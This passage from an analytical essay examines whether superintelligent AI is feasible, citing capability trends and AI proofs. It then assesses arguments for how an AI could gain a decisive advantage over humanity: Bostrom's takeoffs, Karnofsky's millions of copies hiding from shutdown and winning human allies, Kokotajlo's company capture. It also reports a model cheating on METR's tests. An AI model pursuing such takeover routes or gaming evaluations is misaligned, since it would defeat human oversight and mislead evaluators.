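Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2018 that deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) might be approaching a wall. In early 2020 he showed that GPT-2 couldn't reliably complete simple stories about everyday events, such as what happens when someone drops matches on kindling. Later models had little trouble with stories like these. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that in 2029 AI would still fail at three or more of five tasks. One task was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. AI systems now write computer-checkable proofs, some of them very long, so Marcus will probably be wrong about that task. He has been right that models still make confident mistakes and need far more data than a child does.

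Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, predicted in 2022 that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody bothers to write such things down. Models answered the question correctly soon afterwards. He also had a mathematical argument. If each step of an answer has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that n steps all go right is

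P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a model completes 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. The formula doesn't apply to a programmer who runs her code, reads the error message and fixes the bug, or to a model that does the same.

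The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5–10% of the way to human level, and in 2012 he inferred that human level was two to four centuries away at that rate. That forecast now looks far too slow.

Not all of these failed predictions support the feasibility premise. Marcus and LeCun both think human-level AI is possible. They doubted that this method would reach it, and they may still be right. Their record mainly shows that confident claims about what language models can't do have tended to prove wrong. That is a reason to discount new claims of this kind, including claims that a particular weakness will be permanent.

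### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The probability of success follows a fitted curve,

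P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. If β is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon finishes 80% of 10-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks that it completes.

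The table's early figures come from a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the GPT-5 figure from METR, and the figures for the two Claude Opus models from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last figure comes from The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 50 minutes |
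| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 72,000-fold since GPT-2, or about sixteen doublings. In the early years it doubled roughly every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on 20 November, and by Faisal's account the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already found the tenfold rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared by November.

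People who follow these numbers closely have forecast them both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, when they were a little over two. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. A working week is well above her first forecast and well below her second, though the year wasn't over and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

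The trend is more certain than any single figure in it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are also scarce. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR refused to endorse either number. The newest set has longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take people are estimates.

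Equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early climb was therefore less impressive than it looks on the chart, but this doesn't apply to the recent part.

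### Three proofs

AI systems repeatedly solved previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail on anything missing from their training data.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that only one of the seven had been solved before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a flow can reach infinite speed even when the outside force acting on it is smooth, which Quanta Magazine explains as mathematically well-behaved. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster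 says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster is right, the AI had a better starting point than the announcement implied, but it still had to produce the proof.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). That counts against the idea that language models only rearrange what people have already written.

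A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof "working with Claude", the company's model, according to his statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day and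 announced their "full confidence" in it.

Three months earlier, Claude had tried the same problem and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how it did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. That was a fair reading of the August result, but it was out of date by late November.

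Alpöge is an expert, and the Riemann proof doesn't show what Claude could have done without him. But together, the three results put AI at or above the level of the best human mathematicians at finding proofs.

### Checkable and open-ended work

AI can practise mathematics by itself because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between such verifiable tasks and open-ended ones, where success is harder to define. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

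Models also fell short in other tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of staff at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

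In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing company data on how AI performs in employees' real work with horizons he infers from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Faisal's account, the internal figures are about 16 and 9 minutes. Some of this difference may come from the tasks people give AI, since real requests can be vague or even impossible, but it is hard to explain a factor of 33 this way.

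Whether the gap is growing depends on the task. Faisal reports that a year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", even though nobody at METR would use the result. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so no one can yet fit a trend to them.

The gap matters for the feasibility premise because a superintelligence would have to exceed people in virtually all important domains. These include choosing research directions and military strategies, which is closer to open-ended work than to proving a theorem. A machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still be a mediocre strategist. Building better strategists may still be possible. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

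### A worked example

How far should the three proofs raise someone's confidence that people can build far-superhuman AI? Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate this. You give each hypothesis a prior probability, multiply it by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%. The figures below are only illustrative. Imagine someone in 2015 who considers three possibilities:

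- **Scaling:** far-superhuman AI is feasible, and bigger neural networks will go most of the way.
- **Another route:** it is feasible, but only by a very different method.
- **Barrier:** people will never manage to build it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the proofs by 2026 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 60% |
| Another route | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 30% |
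| Barrier | 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 10% |

Her confidence in feasibility, which covers the first two rows, rises from 60% to 90%. But her confidence in scaling rises sixfold, because scaling gave her a definite reason to expect success by this route and this date. Most of the rise in her confidence in feasibility comes from scaling, which was one of the ways feasibility could be true.

A second person thinks that problems with checkable answers are a special case. He gives the proofs a 20% chance under both "another route" and "barrier", since neural networks might master mathematics and then get stuck. Starting from the same priors as the first person, he becomes only slightly more confident in feasibility, going from 60% to 65%. The two agree about what happened in 2026 but disagree about how surprising the proofs would have been if far-superhuman AI were out of reach.

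His position is reasonable if he held it before the proofs appeared. If he adopted it afterwards, Hitchcock and Sober's warning applies to him as much as to any believer, because he has fitted his view to the latest result. He can make up for this by naming an open-ended task that he expects AI to keep failing.

### The charge of explaining only afterwards

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "only ever explains data after the fact". They write that the two "neither anticipated the current paradigm of language models" nor predicted that models this capable would be easy to make friendly. When the evidence seemed to go against them, according to the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their theories had always been compatible with it.

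They mainly dispute the claim that AI will have alien goals. They point out, for instance, that Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that flatter users or praise Hitler as evidence of alien drives, although people do both too. They say much less against the capability premises and seem to accept a good deal of them. They expect AIs to become powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances, and they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

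The part of the charge about language models also applies to capability. Yudkowsky expected insight to matter more than scale, so anyone who now cites scaling as proof that he was right is fitting his view to the evidence after the fact. Progress in language models doesn't support the claim that AI could improve itself explosively either, since people and growing computer budgets have driven most of that progress so far.

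The rest of the charge fits less well. Marxists had to change their theory or add an excuse when wages rose, but believers in the feasibility premise didn't have to do either when language models succeeded. The premise allowed for many developments, including these models, so their success supports it only modestly, but its believers haven't evaded a refutation. Some people who took the idea of human-level AI seriously also made predictions that could have proved wrong, including Legg's date and Moravec's hardware estimate, and these have held up better than the consensus of their time. The scaling forecasts did better still. In Lakatos's terms, scaling has been a progressive programme, while the bare claim that superintelligence is possible has mostly benefited from other people's predictions.

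A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the worrying behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That is a reasonable defence of arguing ahead of the evidence, but it works less well for feasibility, because weaker systems already exist and anyone can make predictions about what the next ones will or won't be able to do.

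## How a superintelligent AI could gain a decisive advantage

The argument that superior ability would give an AI superior power usually goes like this:

1. One AI becomes far more capable than any person, organisation or rival AI.
2. Its abilities include some that bring power, such as planning, research and persuasion.
3. It uses them to gain resources, such as money, new technology and human helpers.
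4. It gains enough of these before anyone catches up with it or stops it.
5. So it could overpower everyone else.

### Leads and takeoffs

Bostrom's version of the argument in *Superintelligence* depends mostly on timing. He compares the front-runner's lead over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks, a project with a lead of several months finishes before any rival starts. In a takeoff lasting decades, many projects go through it together and none gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

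To see how long leads usually are, he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The slower country trailed by about 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles that carry several warheads. The median lag was 20 months.

Takeoffs of intermediate length are harder to judge. Bostrom imagines one that lasts a year, with a leader six months ahead:

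| Milestone | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| The AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

The lead is six months throughout, but the gap in ability grows enormously. In month 12 the leader has a superintelligence, while the follower's AI still depends mainly on human engineers. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, but that doesn't quite follow, because the leader would have to disable its rival within six months, before the rival reaches the same level. His argument therefore depends most on ability rising very steeply at the end of the takeoff, and the estimates of the return to research don't settle whether it would.

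The leader's advantage also depends on how easily followers can copy it. Bostrom expects an AI to keep secrets better than a company, since it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group objected that a government able to see the leader's code could run it. Another member replied that the code might not suit the government's computers, and that the government might be slow to realise it had fallen behind.

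The objection is strong. Soviet spies obtained details of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a thief with enough computers could run a stolen AI almost at once. Bostrom's best example against it is cryptography, where British government mathematicians discovered two of the most important ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics didn't find them until 1976 and 1978.

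### Six abilities

Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. He says an AI that is good enough at one of these has a "superpower". An AI wouldn't need all six to begin with. One that excelled at improving its own intelligence could give itself the others, and one that excelled at strategy could get people to improve it.

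According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Under this definition, it is fairly safe to infer power from ability, because an agent that planned better than everyone else put together would be very hard to beat. But the definition also makes it harder to show that an AI would have any superpowers. An AI could be a far better strategist than any general in history and still not be better than all the world's governments, companies and other AIs working together. *Superintelligence 8* also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

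### What held human powers back

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated using or threatening a first strike, but the US government never tried to conquer the world. Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations hold back, and thinks these reasons might not apply to an AI.

One deterrent to conquest is that people dislike large gambles. A state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. That gamble breaks even on average, so an agent that cared only about the average outcome would be indifferent to it, and would accept it at 11%. People also follow moral rules and worry that a revolution won't go as planned. Conquest is expensive too, although a big enough technological lead would make it much cheaper.

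Human conspirators are also held back because they can't trust one another. Suppose sixty people out of a hundred could seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do the same to the other fifteen. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason to leave the existing order alone. Bostrom argues that an AI acting as a single unified agent wouldn't have this problem.

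Most of these reasons concern whether an AI would use its advantage, which depends on its goals. But internal division also limits what a group can do. An AI might be able to keep a plan to seize the world secret, which a ministry with ten thousand employees can't do for long. However, companies run today's AI systems as huge numbers of separate copies, so a defender of the argument would have to show that the copies would act together.

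### Christiano's arithmetic

In a dissenting note to Katja Grace's reading group in 2014, Christiano argued that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate, because they spread and because an inventor usually gains more by selling a technology than by keeping it. In his view, a small group can stay ahead only if its technology makes it productive enough to outweigh its small size.

He gave the example of a project with a $1 billion budget. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it could do as much as $1 trillion of ordinary spending, which was still less than the roughly $1.8 trillion the world's militaries then spent each year. At 10,000 times, it would do as much as $10 trillion of spending, or roughly an eighth of world output.

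Military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which implies world output of about $115 trillion. A billion-dollar project that became 1,000 times more productive would match 35% of military spending, and one that became 10,000 times more productive would match about 9% of world output. Christiano's point would be slightly stronger today if the leading projects still cost a billion dollars.

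They cost much more. OpenAI's spending on compute alone had reached $13 billion by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, and Alphabet planned to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The table gives the productivity increase each budget would need. The combined figure for the three largest military spenders, $1,480 billion, is also from SIPRI.

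| Budget | To match US, Chinese and Russian military spending | To match all military spending | To match world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,480 times | 2,887 times | about 115,000 times |
| $13 billion | 114 times | 222 times | about 8,900 times |
| $205 billion | 7 times | 14 times | about 560 times |

A 10,000-fold increase gave Christiano's project a modest share of world output. The same increase would take a $13 billion project to $130 trillion, which is more than total world output. The arithmetic was a good reason for scepticism in 2014, but it is a much weaker one now.

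The table measures only money. A very productive software company still doesn't have the weapons that armies have built up over decades. The multiples are also relative to everyone else, so if rivals become 1,000 times more productive at the same time, nobody gains an advantage.

Another member of the group objected that a project would only need to defeat the world's armies, not outproduce its economy, and that it could steal what it didn't make. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to get away with stealing theirs. He accepted that a very fast rise in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if what it owned suddenly became far more important. He therefore shares Bostrom's view of what a sudden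 jump would lead to, but not of how likely one is.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI that can do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first one could run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

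10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The division is correct, but the inputs are very uncertain. Both come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation AI will need partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky's figure for running the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate would reduce the population to 32 million. His training figure of 10³⁰ operations is also enormous. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, so it would take about 270 years to do that many. An AI that needed less computation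 to train would have a smaller first population. If human-level AI needed only 10²⁸ operations, Karnofsky's running figure would give 3.2 million copies.

Later estimates vary widely:

- Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers on the tasks its models could already do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the brain's gives only about 100,000. (Epoch AI describes this gap as 500-fold, but its own figures make it about 70-fold.)
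- Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.
- AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computers. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do, or over 800 million if the company used all its computers.

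Tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents is therefore a reasonable guess for the first few years of such AI, although that number would be far too high for 2025.

But 317 million copies is slightly less than the population of the United States, which has the world's most expensive armed forces and still couldn't conquer everyone else. Karnofsky treats the figure as a starting point. The copies would have the skills of well-paid scientists and engineers, so they could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Their number might then reach billions.

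Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find places to run that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down, for example by winning human allies or hiding what they were doing. He also assumes, explicitly for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate with one another against humanity. Without that coordination, the 317 million copies would only be a very large workforce. His argument depends mostly on these two assumptions.

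### A slow takeoff, and a retraction

Many people who doubt Bostrom's scenario expect a slow takeoff with many competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argued that this wouldn't rule out a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument is:

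1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years would be enough.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length.
4. A leading project could keep its lead for a few years by keeping its discoveries secret.
5. So even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage.

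Kokotajlo put the chance of this at 30% or more. To support the first step, he points out that new warships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he imagines all of 1939 Germany arriving in the world of 1910. It is easy to believe that Germany would have won the battles, but less clear that it could then have governed every continent.

In a 2021 follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo admitted that the fourth step contained a "big mistake" that none of the earlier post's critics seemed to have noticed. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

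Suppose the leading project needs a 30-year lead to gain a decisive advantage. It has 300 secret ideas, and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year, so they would catch up in three years. Now suppose that progress becomes ten times faster, mostly because of ideas that everyone can use. The project then needs a lead of only three years, but its rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and would catch up in 0.3 years. The acceleration hasn't helped, because the project still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

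The original argument would work if every project found all its own ideas, because a three-year lead would then remain a three-year lead. It fails to the extent that projects benefit from each other's progress, which is a large part of what people mean by a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo judged that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, though a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably still get a decisive advantage.

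According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, and that AIs might already have taken over the company. By then Kokotajlo was also paying less attention to decisive advantage and more to points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a takeover. In Lakatos's terms, Kokotajlo was revising the protective belt, and was unusually honest about it, having found the error and recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the year's best. The revision also made the claim easier to satisfy, since a point of no return can come well before anyone can dominate the world.

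### Cortés and Pizarro

Defenders often cite the Spanish conquests as proof that a small force can overpower millions. One member of KatjaGrace's group wrote that a few hundred men conquered a large empire without reinforcement from the Old World, and that this was no fluke because both Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro did it. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the Spaniards' opponents, and that the Spaniards had taken rulers hostage and had large numbers of local allies.

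The history supports much of this reply. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan, their capital, with heavy losses. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés captured the city in 1521, he had tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. He had also received Spanish reinforcements, including most of an army that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men in 1532, just after a civil war over the throne that followed the death of an earlier emperor, probably from a European disease. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

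Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' local allies make the precedent more relevant, because an AI takeover might look like a war between groups of people, with an AI advising one side and ending up in charge. The Spaniards could persuade some of the Aztecs' neighbours to fight for them, so they didn't need to be stronger than the Aztecs and all their neighbours combined.

The other conditions apply less well to an AI. Smallpox helped the Spaniards by accident, and an AI couldn't count on similar luck. The Aztecs had no way to attack Spain, whereas people control the computers that an AI runs on. Two successes also don't show how often such attempts succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the army sent to arrest Cortés, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

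Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists cases in which much stronger powers failed. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but didn't achieve its goals. No one has subdued the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel Island, who have only Stone Age technology. Some of these examples are weaker than others. American forces overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks, and India could easily take North Sentinel but forbids people to go there. In most of these cases, the stronger side was limited partly by how much money it would spend and how many deaths it would accept. Mateusz accepts that an AI might be able to take over even if no country could use AI to impose its values on the world without causing morally unacceptable harm.

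### Losing to a move nobody can name

Critics often ask how, exactly, an AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we don't need to know, and compare the situation with playing chess against a much stronger program:

1. You can't predict the program's moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does.
2. You can still predict that it will beat you.
3. A superintelligence would surpass humanity as the program surpasses you.
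4. So we should expect to lose to it, even though nobody can say how.

Bostrom similarly argues that if a superintelligence has no equals and people haven't prepared effective safety measures, we can expect it to reshape the world to suit its goals, even if we don't know how it would do so. He treats any scenario people can think of as at best a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently it could do this.

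The first two steps are right, and they show why a common inference is mistaken. Failing to think of a way an AI could overpower us is poor evidence that there isn't one, particularly when the AI is better at finding strategies than we are. For example, someone in the year 1500 couldn't have described how a submarine might sink a ship.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison in the third step. In chess, both sides start with the same pieces. If the program starts with only its king and pawns, any decent club player will beat it, however well it plays. Humanity starts with the power stations, the factories and the armies. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence might discover technologies that nobody knows are possible, which would be like adding new pieces during the game. That is a good reason not to feel safe, but it doesn't show that the new technologies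 would be enough to overcome humanity's initial advantage.

People might also be better equipped by the time a superintelligent AI exists. A commenter on Aaronson's blog post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared the book's scenario to predicting an asteroid strike in a hundred years while assuming no progress in deflecting asteroids. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argued that if AI about as good as people at a wide range of work exists for several years before far-superhuman AI, the far-superhuman AI will arrive in a very different world.

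The argument doesn't specify a mechanism, so critics can't refute it by showing that a particular one would fail. A defender can give up any number of scenarios, as the Newtonian gave up her proposed planet and dust cloud, and still expect humanity to lose. The defender could make the claim easier to test by saying how large a disadvantage she thinks a given amount of extra ability can overcome. Chess players measure this by removing pieces from the stronger side until both sides win equally often.

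## Human dominance over other animals as evidence

People who expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence, but can't say how, often point to a contest that intelligence seems to have won already. A male gorilla is about twice as heavy as a man and several times as strong, yet gorillas survive only where people leave them enough forest and keep poachers out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of ending up in their position the "gorilla problem". The argument is:

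1. Humans control the fate of other animals, including much stronger ones.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than humans.
4. So such AI could control the fate of humans.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) concludes that people will have to keep power permanently over systems far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. He notes that Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would at some stage take control.

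The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he adds premises about what the AIs would want. His capability premises are that intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually be better at the tasks that keep people in control. Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but "very far from airtight logic". Step 2 is the most doubtful, because humans differ from gorillas in more than intelligence.

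### Brains or culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks step 2 overstates the role of individual brains. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review sympathetic to the general view of his book, Clarke and Heyes (2016) explain that he attributes human dominance to cumulative culture. Each generation learns tools, techniques and customs from the last and improves some of them, until people depend on things that none of them could have invented alone.

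*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports this with the fate of John Franklin's Arctic expedition. Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and every man died. The sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or sew caribou-skin clothing. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903 and 1904, learned these skills from the Netsilik, and survived with his crew.

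The two expeditions differed in size as well as knowledge. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen's party had seven people and the Inuit of the region lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed Franklin's crew.

A second case from Boyd and colleagues avoids this problem. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered these tools and badly needed them, but couldn't reinvent them. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population began to grow again.

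Together, these cases make it very hard to believe that individual intelligence alone explains human success. But they don't show that intelligence is unimportant, since a chimpanzee would not learn to build a kayak even after forty years with the Netsilik.

### Apes and toddlers

If humans were simply better at thinking in general, young children should outperform apes at every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction with 16 tasks, which took each participant three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities or use a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding a pointing gesture. The table gives the share of trials that each group got right.

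| Group | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 105 children aged two and a half | about 68% | about 74% |
| 106 chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| 32 orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall. The chimpanzees were better at some, such as using the stick and adding quantities, and the children were better at others, such as judging causes before they acted. The children did far better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special early talent for learning from others, and that most other human abilities develop from it.

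This result fits Henrich's account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so it doesn't show how adults of the two species compare. A human also ran every test, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

Later work with the same tests raises a more serious doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found a similar result for ravens. Either apes are no cleverer than baboons and ravens, or the tests are too coarse to detect some large differences in intelligence. If the tests are too coarse, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks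 is weak evidence of similar intelligence.

### Three hundred thousand years

The timing of human dominance is better evidence for Henrich's view. If human brains were enough to control other species, humans should have gained control soon after those brains evolved. The dates in the table are approximate, and the last column shows how much of our species' history had passed by each date.

| Event | Years ago | History already past |
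|---|---|---|
| Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0% |
| People reach Australia | 45,000 | 85% |
| Most of Australia's largest animals are extinct | 40,000 | 87% |
| Farming begins | 12,000 | 96% |
| Most of the largest animals in the Americas are extinct | 11,000 | 96% |
| Writing begins | 5,000 | 98% |
| The Industrial Revolution begins | 250 | 99.9% |

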